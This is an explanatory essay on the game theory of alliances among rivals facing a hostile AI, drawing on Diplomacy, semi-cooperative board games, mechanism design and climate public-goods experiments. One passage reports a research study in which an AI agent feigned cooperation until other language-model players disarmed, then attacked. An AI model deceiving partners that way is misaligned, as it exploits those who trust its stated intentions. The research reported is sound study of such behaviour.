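# When self-interested players can sustain an alliance against a hostile AI

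## The problem and the ideas needed to analyse it

In an alliance, two or more players coordinate against another player while each keeps its own goals. Rivals form alliances in war, business and games, and they often break them. An alliance against a hostile artificial intelligence (AI) is a special case because the AI's victory would be a loss for every other player. Even rivals who want to beat one another therefore have a reason to stop the AI together. Whether that reason is strong enough to sustain the alliance depends on what each player stands to gain, what each expects the others to do, and the rules under which they deal with one another.

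Suppose three rivals, A, B and C, face a hostile AI. They might be states, companies or people. Each has a strength of 4 and the AI has a strength of 10, so it would beat any one or two of them but lose to all three together. A rival that joins the fight loses 1 point, whether or not the allies win. If they win, they gain spoils worth 12 points, which they plan to share equally. If the AI wins, they gain nothing. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows three difficulties. First, A has to decide whether to join before it knows that B and C will. Second, once the fight has begun, A may be tempted to hold back its forces or make a separate peace. Third, after a victory, B and C, who together are twice as strong as A, may see no reason to give A its share.

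### Three meanings of "hostile AI"

In a strategy game, a hostile AI is a computer-run rival whose success the rules set against everyone else's. It need not have any aims outside the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) had language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) play the board game Diplomacy, and gave each model it benchmarked 20 games against the same six opponents. By repeating games, researchers can compare players, or change one rule and watch the effect. They can't learn much about a model's settled character this way, because its results can change with its instructions. One small model went from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10 when the team rewrote its instructions to push it towards attack.

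In an exercise, one person plays the AI, others play governments or companies, and a referee usually decides what each move achieves. Exercises reveal options and disagreements that a table of numbers leaves out. But organisers can seldom run one more than a few times, the referee's judgement determines much of the result, and the person playing the AI has only human intelligence. An alliance that wins has beaten that person's idea of an AI, which may differ from how a real one would act.

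"Hostile AI" can also mean a real AI system that pursues goals opposed to people's. Tests and incidents involving actual systems can show what those systems are able and inclined to do, but not how well rival governments or companies would hold together against one, since no such group has yet had to. The evidence on that question is indirect and comes from mathematics, laboratory experiments, games and exercises. In *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, Forgó (2004) distinguishes game theorists, who study how rational players ought to act, from experimenters, who study what real players do, and treats a big gap between the two as a reason to refine the theory or abandon it.

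### Payoffs and equilibrium

A payoff is a number measuring how good an outcome is for one player. A's payoff is 3 if all three rivals join (a third of the spoils, minus what A loses by joining), −1 if A joins and the AI wins, and 0 if A stays out and the AI wins. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

All three rivals joining is a Nash equilibrium here, because a rival that pulled out would drop from 3 to 0. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because a rival that joined alone would drop from 0 to −1. The same players facing the same enemy can settle into either outcome, so a common enemy is not enough to produce an alliance. Each rival must also expect the others to join.

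In this version every rival is pivotal: its contribution decides whether the defence succeeds. If the AI's strength is lowered to 7, any two rivals can beat it. C can then free ride, which means staying out of the fight while A and B defeat the AI and still collecting a third of the spoils. C ends with 4, and A and B with 3 each. All three joining is therefore no longer an equilibrium, so the weaker AI is easier to beat but leads to a less complete alliance.

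### The dilemma between two allies

In a social dilemma, all the players would do better by cooperating, but temptation or fear leads each of them not to. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the other gets S, the sucker's payoff. In the simplest version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

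A player's essay, *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory*, contains a wartime example. France and Germany have allied against Britain and left their shared border unguarded so that both can send everything north. Progress against Britain is slow. Each could do far better by turning on the other, and each knows that the other has noticed. With invented numbers, and France's payoff first, the position looks like this:

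| | Germany keeps the alliance | Germany attacks France |
|---|---|---|
| **France keeps the alliance** | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| **France attacks Germany** | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

If Germany keeps the alliance, France gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping it too. If Germany attacks, France gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by keeping the alliance. Attacking is better for France either way, and the same reasoning applies to Germany. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept the alliance. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

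*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) uses a broader definition of a social dilemma. It requires R > P and R > S, plus at least one of T > R, which the paper calls greed, and P > S, which it calls fear. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma between two players inside a larger zero-sum game. France and Germany have both greed and fear, while the three rivals facing an AI of strength 10 have only fear. If C is certain to join, then for A and B, R is 3, P is 0 and S is −1. T is only 0, because a rival that deserts its partner lets the AI win.

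If fear is the only problem, good evidence that the others will join the fight may be enough to solve it. But it won't remove greed, because if France were sure that Germany would join, it would have even more reason to attack Germany's open border.

### Why a third player matters

In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. With two players, one's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both gain by cooperating. Forgó gives an example in which the first player picks Top or Bottom, the second picks Left or Right, and the second pays the first. The payment is 1 for Top and Left, 2 for Top and Right, 3 for Bottom and Left, and 4 for Bottom and Right. The first player can guarantee receiving at least 3 by picking Bottom, and the second can guarantee paying no more than 3 by picking Left, so neither needs to trust the other or even talk to them.

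*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern game theory, with the observation that a third player changes the character of a game by making coalitions possible. The three rivals face this as soon as they have defeated the AI and have 12 points of spoils to divide. Every point that one rival takes is a point the others do not get. (The total is 12 rather than zero, but a fixed total gives the players the same incentives.) Any two rivals have a combined strength of 8 against the third's 4, so A and B can agree to take 6 each and leave C with nothing. C can then offer B 7 and keep 5, which is better for both of them. A, now left with nothing, can offer C 6.

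No division of the 12 points among the three players ends the bargaining by itself. The two players with the smallest shares always hold at most 8 points between them, and they could take all 12 by combining. Someone can therefore always make a better offer, unless something outside the bargaining holds a settlement in place.

The prospect of that quarrel affects the decision to join. If C expects to be the one left out, joining brings it −1 and staying out brings it 0. So C stays out, the alliance is too weak to win, and A and B lose the spoils they hoped to divide. But if each rival would lose 10 points from an AI victory, C does better to fight even with no hope of a share, since −1 is better than −10. C will join for this reason only if it believes that the danger is that great and that the defence will fail without its help.

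In the essay on Diplomacy, the author, playing Italy, allied with Turkey against Austria and then took Yemen, a territory the agreement had promised to Turkey. Turkey let it go while Austria was still a threat. Several game years later, when Austria was no longer dangerous, Turkey captured half of Italy's empire, partly because Italy had taken Yemen.

### Choosing the rules

So far the rules have been fixed, and the players have chosen their best strategies under them. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to choose the rules. Maskin's Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design* (2007), describes it as the engineering side of economic theory. The designer starts with the outcome he wants and asks whether any institution, or mechanism, would lead self-interested people to it. He usually cannot order the outcome directly, because the players know things that he does not.

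In Maskin's example, an energy authority chooses one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. The best compromise is oil if they care mostly about the present (state 1) and gas if they care a good deal about the future (state 2). Alice and Bob know which state holds, but the authority does not. Suppose the authority asks them and tosses a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority learns nothing and picks the right fuel half the time.

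Maskin then changes the rules so that Alice chooses Top or Bottom and Bob chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Top and Right coal, Bottom and Left nuclear power, and Bottom and Right gas. In state 1 Bob likes nuclear power best, then oil, coal and gas, so Left is better for him whatever Alice does. Alice prefers oil to nuclear power in that state, so she chooses Top and they get oil. In state 2 Alice likes nuclear power best, then gas, coal and oil, so Bottom is better for her whatever Bob does. Bob prefers gas to nuclear power, so he chooses Right and they get gas. The outcome is right in both states, although neither player tries to help the authority.

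The goal is for all three rivals to join, fight and share as agreed. Joining must be worth at least as much to each as staying out, which economists call voluntary participation. Keeping to the agreement must also be worth at least as much as cheating on it, which is close to what they call incentive compatibility. If a refund returns each joiner's 1 point whenever fewer than three join, joining can never leave a rival worse off than staying out. A fine of 2 points for staying out, even without the refund, would give a stronger incentive to join. If both others join, a rival gets 3 by joining and −2 by staying out; in every other case it gets −1 by joining and −2 by staying out. Joining is then best whatever the others do, so the equilibrium in which nobody joins disappears, provided someone can collect the fine.

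The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), written for the general public, explains that worthwhile joint projects fail because the beneficiaries understate their benefits in order to pay less. A rival that is terrified of the AI has the same motive to appear calm. The article also analyses the sale of a piano when neither side knows what it is worth to the other. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, even under the best possible rules the sale goes through only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so some sales that would benefit both sides are lost. Some mutually beneficial alliances are probably lost in the same way, whatever the rules.

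### A diplomatic system in a box

A diplomatic system is the set of rules that determines what players may say, promise, trade, enforce and win. The board game Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer devised in the 1950s, is a compact example, and a good deal of research uses it as a setting.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Every power starts with three, except Russia, which has four. A player who reaches 18 centres wins outright. Otherwise the survivors may agree to share a draw, or the players may set a time limit in advance. Before each turn the players talk, in private or in public, and may say anything. Nothing they say or sign binds them. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously.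 All units are equally strong and there are no dice, so a player normally dislodges a defender by having a second unit support the attack. That second unit can belong to another player. A player needs help to survive but, in the words of Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), "must eventually stand alone" to win.

Each part of such a system is something a designer could change:

| Part of the system | What the designer decides | Diplomacy's setting |
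|---|---|---|
| Victory | Whether one player, several or all can win | One winner, or a shared draw |
| Talk | Who may speak to whom, when, and how privately | Free talk before every turn |
| Agreements | Which promises bind, and what players may trade | No promise binds |
| Moves | Whether players act in turn or together, and what they can see | Secret orders, revealed together |
| Penalties | Who punishes a breach, and how | Only the other players, if they choose |
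| Membership | Who may join, leave or expel an ally | Anyone, at any time |
| Spoils | Whether shares are fixed, negotiable or open to seizure | Whoever occupies a centre keeps it |
| Length | Whether players know when the game will end | Open-ended, or a limit known in advance |

Diplomacy has no built-in hostile player, unlike semi-cooperative games, in which all players can lose together but only one or some can win. The nearest equivalent is whichever power is closest to 18 centres. Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, observes that players commonly attack the strongest country, so the leader keeps changing.

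Players have also found ways to enforce agreements that the rules of Diplomacy don't. *Diplomacy as a Game Theory Laboratory* describes a game in which its author played Britain and a friend played France. Both also held land and titles in a separate role-playing game, whose king enforced any oath that a noble had witnessed. They swore an oath in the role-playing game to stay allies throughout the Diplomacy game, or lose everything they owned in the role-playing one. The alliance held so firmly that Britain could occupy the French city of Brest as a ruse to convince Germany that the two were at war. Britain won, and some people called the oath cheating.

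Calhamer recommends a method that needs no king, in which two neighbours agree to keep their forces out of certain spaces along their border that contain no supply centres. An ally who breaks the agreement captures nothing on the first move, so the other has time to respond. In Calhamer's experience, such agreements tend to last because neither side gains much by surprise.

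## How victory conditions create or remove reasons to ally

Once the three rivals had beaten the AI, they had 12 points to divide, and each could hope for a share. Many games instead offer a single indivisible prize. In a semi-cooperative game of this kind, the players must stop a common threat together, but then one of them wins and the rest lose. A player who is far behind will probably lose whether the defence succeeds or fails, so it may see no point in contributing to the defence.

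### What helping is worth

Suppose a player gets 1 if it wins, s if a rival wins and 0 if the threat defeats everyone. The others stop the threat with probability p if the player does nothing, and its help raises that probability to p + d. Once the threat is gone, the player wins with probability q and a rival wins with probability 1 − q, so stopping the threat is worth q + (1 − q)s to the player. Helping therefore adds d(q + (1 − q)s) to the player's expected payoff. A self-interested player helps if this gain is larger than what it gives up by helping.

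A player may have a 5% chance of winning (q = 0.05) but be able to raise the chance of stopping the threat by 40 percentage points (d = 0.4). If it regards a rival's win as no better than defeat for everyone, s is 0 and helping is worth 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If it regards a rival's win as half as good as its own, s is 0.5 and helping is worth 0.4 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.21. If helping means giving up something worth 0.1, the player refuses in the first case and helps in the second, even though the threat is just as dangerous and the player just as useful against it. The player switches to helping when s reaches about 0.21.

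With d still at 0.4, the value of helping varies with the player's prospects as follows:

| Chance of winning afterwards | s = −0.1 | s = 0 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 33% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The value a player places on a rival's victory, s, hardly matters to a player who expects to win, but it largely determines whether a losing player has reason to help. In a game with one winner, most players are losing by the end. A player with no chance of winning and an s of 0 gains nothing by helping, however much its help would achieve. If s is negative, meaning that the player would rather see everyone lose than see a rival win, the player may even do better by helping the threat.

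Helping can also weaken a player for the contest that follows. If it lowers q, the player's chance of winning that contest, by e, the player's expected payoff falls by a further (p + d)e(1 − s). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.4, a drop of 10 percentage points in q lowers the payoff by 0.09 when s is 0, but by 0.045 when s is 0.5. So a player that minds losing to a rival less gains more from helping and also loses less from being weakened.

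### Blackmail and spite

A player with little to lose can demand concessions in return for its help. Suppose that only two players face the threat and that s is 0 for both. Once the threat is gone, the leader has a 95% chance of winning and the trailing player 5%. They stop the threat with probability 0.9 if both fight and 0.5 if the leader fights alone, and fighting lowers the trailing player's payoff by 0.1. If the leader fights alone, its chance of winning the game is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. It would do better to give up part of its lead in exchange for help, as long as the trailing player's chance of winning after the threat is gone rose to no more than about 47%. The trailing player would accept anything above about 14%. Its threat to stay out is believable because staying out lowers its expected payoff by only 0.02 and avoids the 0.1 loss from fighting. If its s were 0.5, staying out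 would give up 0.21 to avoid the same 0.1 loss, so the leader could ignore its threat to stay out.

Some players threaten to make others lose along with them. A commenter on the essay *Semi-cooperative board games and the win/loss binary* describes Nemesis, a survival game set on a spaceship full of aliens, in which each player has a personal objective. The commenter says it is not uncommon for a player to announce that nobody is leaving until the others have helped with that objective, or they will all die. In Diplomacy, a player can threaten to "throw" the game to one of the rivals. In *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer says he would have preferred a victory threshold lower than 18 supply centres, perhaps 16 or 12, if low thresholds did not make such threats too effective.

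In Twilight Struggle, a two-player game about the Cold War, if nuclear war breaks out, the player whose turn it is loses and the opponent wins. The essay considers a variant in which both would lose. A player who was behind could then start a war out of spite, and since starting one is easy, nobody could beat a spiteful opponent. The actual rule removes this threat because a player who starts a war on their own turn gives the opponent the win. It does allow some odd tricks, such as boycotting the Olympic Games, which can sometimes force a war during the opponent's turn and win the game. The rule also works only because a game designer can decide who loses a nuclear war, whereas in an actual catastrophe, being blameless would not help anyone survive.

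Another commenter would keep the scores close so that a desperate opponent still had some hope of winning. This amounts to raising the opponent's q. The leader gives up part of its lead, as it would by giving in to a blackmailer, but does so before anyone has made a threat.

### Second places and draws

A designer can raise s by rewarding second and third place. If second place is worth 0.5, a player who cannot win can still gain by stopping the threat. But players do not always value places as the designer intends. According to the essay, a player in a tournament that counts only first places should prefer any chance of coming first to a certain second place, yet many people fight for second anyway.

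Rewarding second place can also destroy an alliance if a player can come second by letting the threat win. Calhamer made this objection in 1974, when some Diplomacy players wanted credit for a "strong second". The common threat in Diplomacy is usually the power closest to winning. If a player gets z when the threat wins, helping is worth d(q + (1 − q)s − z). For the player with q = 0.05 and s = 0.5, raising z from 0 to 0.5 reduces the value of helping from 0.21 to 0.01. Calhamer noted that the leader can offer to help another player come second, because that does not conflict with the leader's own win.

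He described a game played by post in which the three remaining players held 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, but wanted only a win or a draw. The player with 6 would have settled for second, but attacking the player with 11 would have let the leader win at once. Neither had a better option, so the two joined forces and eventually got a three-way draw.

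In the board game Mistborn: House War, a player can gain even more from a common disaster. According to another of the essay's commenters, the player with the most imperial favour wins if the empire survives, and the player with the least wins if it falls. Anyone far enough behind therefore has a strong reason to bring the empire down. Players keep their favour scores hidden, so the others cannot be sure who that is.

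When a draw gives the survivors a prize to share, even one smaller than the prize for winning, a player with no hope of winning has a reason to help stop the leader. If the prize is d and k players would share it equally, that player gains d/k. With d = 0.4 and three survivors, the gain is about 0.13. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series on Diplomacy competitions, describes draw-size scoring, in which an outright winner takes all the points and the players still in the game share them equally in a draw. Each player in a four-way draw therefore gets a quarter of the points.

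Equal shares of a draw give even the smallest power a reason to keep fighting, which Calhamer thought mattered because the leader might win if a small power collapsed. But they also give allies a reason to eliminate one another, because each share rises from 25% to 33% when four survivors become three. Diplomacy players call such eliminations "draw-whittling". *Tournament Scoring* adds that players sure of a reasonable draw seldom risk breaking an alliance to try for a win, which makes for dull games. Calhamer thought that if a draw is worth too much, players aim for it from the start, and if it is worth too little, they have less reason to unite against the leader.

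Some competitions give larger powers a larger share of a draw. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) describes sum-of-squares scoring, in which each survivor's share of a drawn game is proportional to the square of its number of centres. In a draw at 17, 11 and 6 centres, the smallest power would get 8% of the points instead of the third it would get from an equal split. It would have far less reason to hold out, although the alliance might need it just as much. Both scoring methods divide a fixed number of points, so the players as a group gain nothing by cooperating.

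Even so, the prospect of a draw can quickly turn enemies into allies. In *Scoring Draws*, a Diplomacy player recalls a game in which the four southern powers had fought one another without much progress while France reached 14 centres and looked almost certain to reach 17. All four, along with what was left of Germany, immediately stopped fighting and formed a line across the map, completing it just in time. Calhamer found that players almost always form such alliances too late, often with their forces still placed to fight each other.

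Points that carry over to later rounds also give a losing player something to protect. In the card game Hearts, penalty points add up over several rounds and the lowest total wins, so a player who cannot win the current round still wants to take few points. If someone tries to "shoot the moon", which would give everyone else the maximum penalty for the round, the others may cooperate to prevent it. Here s measures how much a good score now improves a player's chances later. In the last round, s falls back towards 0 for anyone who can no longer win overall.

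### Games with several winners

Other games raise q instead, by letting more than one player win. With a single winner, the players' chances of winning add up to at most 100%, so three equal rivals have a third each. If their goals are separate and compatible, all three might have a 60% chance. With d = 0.4 and s = 0, helping would then be worth 0.24 to each instead of 0.13. In New Angeles, the players run companies that profit from a city and must also keep it from collapsing. Each draws a card naming one opponent and wins by outscoring that opponent, whatever the others score.

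Personal goals do not help once a player's own goal has become impossible. The player's q is then 0, and the original problem returns unless the player values the others' success. The commenter who described Nemesis thinks spite is rarely a serious problem there, because by the time players realise they will fail, they can usually no longer sabotage the ship. The game can also deal out conflicting goals, such as making sure another player does not survive.

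If everyone wins fully whenever the threat is defeated, s is 1 and helping is worth d to every player, whatever its position. Players no longer compete for first place, although each may still prefer to let others do the work. Some groups play this way even when the rules name a single winner. In Castle Panic, players defend a shared tower from monsters, and if it survives, the player with the most points wins. The commenter who described Mistborn: House War reports that most of the groups they played with did not bother to count the points. The same groups disliked Doctor Who: Time of the Daleks, in which everyone loses if the Daleks reach the planet Gallifrey first, because players who could not win wanted nobody to win. The commenter attributes the difference to presentation, since the Doctor Who game gives each player a marker on a race track, whereas in Castle Panic losing a piece of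 the tower feels like a loss for the whole group. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that s depends on how players see the contest as well as on the written rules.

In League of Gamemakers' *Semi-cooperative Games*, a game designer describes running a fantasy adventure with treasure worth real money. Players could reach the largest prizes only by cooperating, but hardly any of the 12 helped another except by accident. Players who could have put a horde of skeletons to sleep saved their spells, about half the characters died, and the survivors brought back little treasure. He concluded from this and similar designs that "we can all win" always degenerates into "I can win".

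*The Problem of Other Players* (Smith, 2005) suggests that prizes available to everyone may not be enough to sustain an alliance. It compares two arcade games in which people fight computer-run enemies. In Joust, killing the other player earns 2,000 points, more than killing a computer-run knight. But Smith judged that two players who team up do better than one who turns on a partner, because human opponents are much more dangerous than computer-run ones. The only obstacle is fear that the partner will attack first. In Gauntlet, the players need each other to advance, but health and treasure go to whoever grabs them. Smith assigned illustrative values of 3 for grabbing while the partner cooperates, 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both grab, and 0 for cooperating while the partner grabs. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, even though no rule says that only one player can win.

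The League of Gamemakers article also recommends letting a player leave with whatever it has collected. A player who leaves can no longer hurt the others out of spite, but it also stops helping them. If the odds of success are the same as in the blackmail example, 0.9 with the player's help and 0.5 without it, and helping lowers its payoff by 0.1, then staying to fight is worth 0.9 × 0.525 − 0.1, or about 0.37, to a player with q = 0.05 and s = 0.5. That player will leave if it can take more than that with it. With s = 0, it would leave for almost anything. Letting players leave therefore suits games in which the others can manage without them, though in a real threat to everyone there may be nowhere to go.

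### Games without a winner

Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of Diplomacy by Mukobi and colleagues, has no winner. Each winter, a power receives welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus its number of units. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as it can, regardless of how many the others have. A power with five centres gets no points that winter if it has five units, and three points if it has two. Everyone can gain by disarming, but a power without units cannot defend its centres.

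On a simplified board with at least six players, mutual disarmament can provably be a Nash equilibrium. Each player takes one neutral centre, and they all disband their units in an agreed year. If one player breaks the agreement, the others seize enough of that player's centres to make cheating unprofitable. The earlier they disarm, the more points they all collect. The plan fails only if they disarm two years before the final year, because a player who cheats then has time to rearm and take undefended centres, and the others don't have time to retaliate.

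They then had language models play the full game, with one model controlling all seven powers. The models took centres from one another much less often than in standard Diplomacy, and GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare. But these players were easy to exploit, and a single hostile player was enough to gain at their expense. The team introduced one that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had largely disarmed or three game years had passed, then switched to a program trained for conquest, and later went back to disarming and collecting points. The others kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it began attacking, and they failed to organise a joint defence. Having no single winner gave the models less reason to attack each other, but it did not make them better at resisting a player that did attack.

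The results come from only five games per condition. Even in standard Diplomacy, the GPT-4 players fought less than people usually do, so some of the peace may be due more to the model than to the rules.

Later research has also used the variant. *DSGBench* (2025), a set of strategy games for testing language models, includes it. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) gave all seven powers to a newer model, Gemma 4, and compared games with ordinary messages, random messages and no messages. Welfare was highest with ordinary messages. The researchers then split the powers into two language groups that could communicate with each other only through a translation program. Welfare changed little, but the number of failed orders and clashes between units varied more. The translator turned "disarmament" into "armament" 46 times, and games with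 more of these errors tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34).

Peacewager 1 is a prototype for "cohabitive games," a class of games its designers have proposed. They object to the usual rule that the player with the most points wins, because it makes every gain for one player a loss for the others and leaves little room for honest deals. In Peacewager 1, players move characters around a landscape and change it. Each player's goals are visible to everyone, and one may score for forests while another scores for fields. Players try to get a high score and are supposed to be indifferent to everyone else's. If a common threat would cut a player's score from 6 points to 0, then help that raises the chance of defeating it by 40 percentage points is worth 2.4 points to that player, regardless of who else benefits.

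Players can still blackmail each other, because the prototype enforces any contract they make. Nobody thought of this during play, but the designers later realised that a player could have bound itself to kill another's piece unless the other destroyed its own mountains. With no winner, some players also found it hard to tell whether they had done well, and the designers have considered setting a target score that counts as success. They have also suggested adding a common enemy to later versions, such as a "Miracle Machine", a trading partner that offers everyone great wealth but keeps asking for more space and will eventually grow too large to need anyone's permission.

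### Victory conditions for an exercise with a hostile AI

Designers of exercises about real AI face the same choice. In D. Scott Phoenix's exercise The Endgame, about 40 people play AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. After attending a preview, another game designer wrote notes in 2026 on how to build a more detailed successor. He rejected a victory rule such as controlling a certain share of the world's data centres, because it would make little sense if advanced AI threatened everyone's survival. He considered giving each faction its own victory conditions, probably known to all, with everyone else losing if the AI met its goal. He also considered having no victory conditions and seeing what happened.

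Under the rule with separate victories, several factions could win, so several could have good reason to hold the AI back. As the designer expected, they would also have reason to sabotage one another. But a faction whose goal had become impossible would have the same incentive as the losing player with s = 0, because the notes include no reward for such a faction if humanity survives. Even a small reward would give it a reason to keep fighting the AI.

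The designer also wanted to keep the AI's abilities secret and have them grow with each new model, until stopping it would take the whole world's effort, if it could be stopped at all. In the formula, d would shrink as the game went on, and the players would not know by how much. By the time a faction had proof of danger, its help might no longer be worth giving. AI companies would have a further reason to delay, because each new model would earn them money.

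Without victory conditions, the players would have to decide for themselves how bad a rival's success would be. This may be closer to the position of real governments, which have no rulebook to rank outcomes. But if an alliance failed, the organisers would find it harder to tell whether the players had lacked a reason to cooperate or had played badly.

### Computer-run rivals as allies

In many strategy games, the computer controls several rulers who can become a human player's allies or enemies. The designers decide what those rulers want and what counts as victory. In the Civilization series, each player leads a people and tries to be the first to meet one of several victory conditions. Shafer (2013), in *Revisiting the Design of Civ 5*, admits that in Civilization V, which he designed, a lifelong ally would readily betray the player late in the game to win. He asks why a player would then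 invest in relationships at all. In the terms used above, these rulers had an s close to 0, so they valued an alliance only while it improved their own chance of winning.

In the *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, Soren Johnson, who led the team behind Old World, says that people playing alone expect computer-run rulers not to betray them suddenly or gang up on whoever is about to win, although they accept both from human opponents. Old World therefore limits ruthless opponents to an optional Competitive AI mode, in which rulers start to dislike a player just for winning, attack one who expands too fast, and unite against the leader near the end. This makes them more useful allies for stopping a player who is about to win, but less reliable ones for anyone who hopes to win.

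Self-interested rulers can also cooperate too much. In *Old World Designer Notes #10*, Johnson recalls that the computer-run rulers in Civilization III traded technologies so freely that they looked like a cartel. Each had good reason to sell, since another ruler would sell the technology if it refused. In Civilization IV, Johnson made them refuse to trade technologies with any player, human or computer, whom they disliked or who was in the lead.

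Designers can make rulers more dependable by basing their behaviour on a score for how they feel about each player. Shafer planned this for his next game, At the Gates. A ruler whose score for the player was −5 would never trade, while one at +10 would always join a war when asked. Players could raise the score by helping in a crisis, such as by sending food during a famine. Civilization VI also gives each ruler a fixed agenda. In PC Gamer, Len Hafer cites China's ruler, who resents anyone else who builds a world wonder. Hafer could therefore weigh the benefit of building the Great Library against the risk of war with China. Some agendas are hidden, so players still have something to find out.

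An AI ruler that always honours its friendships will sometimes help a friend win, and so lose the game itself. Its promises are reliable because it is programmed to act as though the friend's victory had some value, but this also makes it easy to exploit. Johnson found that the best strategy in Civilization IV was to contact every ruler as often as possible and take the most profitable deal, until diplomacy felt like using a vending machine. A ruler that plays to win is harder to exploit, but its promises are reliable only while keeping them helps it win. In his 2008 talk *Playing to Lose*, Johnson drew a related distinction between "good" AI and "fun" AI, and placed Civilization's somewhere in between.

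Rules that apply to every player can make betrayal less sudden while still letting rulers act. Dyce (2021), in *Deep Dive*, describes how his team designed diplomacy for the historical strategy game Humankind. He argues that a purely rational player will hide its plans until opponents have no time to counter them, so attacks come without warning. In an early version, a player who had suffered a wrong, such as a military base built near its border, could demand a remedy. If the other side refused or did not answer within 10 turns, the player could declare a "just war". This gave the defender time to prepare, but attackers disliked the fixed wait and often had no grievance to act on. In the released game, each turn that a demand goes unanswered adds to the attacker's public support for war. The opponent still gets warning, and the attacker has more choice over when to act.

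The Total War series has rules that directly encourage alliances. *The Mighty Challenge of Modelling Geopolitical Behaviour in Total War* (Cakmak and Davidson) shows how each computer-run faction lists possible deals and ranks them according to its personality. Some of these deals are treaties with the enemies of its enemies, so two factions may ally just because they are fighting the same opponent. Other deals work against a common defence. A faction may expel an ally it dislikes, send gifts to stronger factions, or offer to become the vassal of one at least 20% stronger. A growing power can therefore attract submission as well as resistance. A player can also win a Total War campaign by allying with every other faction, and a player pursuing that victory would set itself back by betraying any of them.

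## What a shared enemy changes: common defence, free riding and aid between allies

Even in a game that everyone can win together, a player may prefer to let the others fight, because the value of its help depends on how many others are already helping.

### When one more defender matters

Suppose that five players face a hostile AI and that any three of them can stop it. Contributing to the defence reduces a player's payoff by 2, and a failed defence reduces everyone's by 10, whether or not they contributed. A player gains from contributing only when pivotal, meaning that exactly two of the other four contribute. If fewer do, the defence fails anyway, and if more do, it succeeds anyway, so the player would lose 2 without changing the outcome.

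Nobody contributing is an equilibrium, because a lone contributor would lose 12 instead of 10. Exactly three players contributing is also an equilibrium. Each of the three loses 2 but would lose 10 by pulling out, and the other two would gain nothing by joining. But there are ten possible groups of three, every player would rather be outside the group, and the rules don't determine which group contributes.

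If the players have no way to choose a group, each may contribute with the same probability, p. A player is pivotal when exactly two of the other four contribute, which has probability 6p²(1 − p)². Contributing saves a pivotal player 10, so the expected gain from contributing is 60p²(1 − p)². A player will leave the choice to chance only if this gain equals the cost of 2, so in equilibrium 60p²(1 − p)² = 2, and p is about 0.24 or 0.76.

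When each player contributes with probability 0.76, the defence succeeds 91% of the time. At 0.24 it succeeds only 9% of the time, and this lower probability is a tipping point. If players expect one another to contribute with a probability a little above 0.24, each is better off contributing, so the rate climbs towards 0.76. If they expect a little less, they are better off not contributing and the rate falls to zero. If each player were certain that everyone else would contribute, each would prefer not to, because no single contribution would change the outcome.

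### Experiments with a shared disaster

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested a game of this kind on 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the treatment. Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%.

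A student who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If everyone paid nothing, each student would keep an average of €4 when the risk of losing the money was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right not to pay for success. The five groups that failed at 90% are more worrying, since every member would have done much better had the group succeeded.

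Those students could watch one another's payments but could not negotiate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought returned €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest treatment, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

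When students knew the target, 18 of 20 groups reached it, including all ten that did not know the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. The other two groups failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

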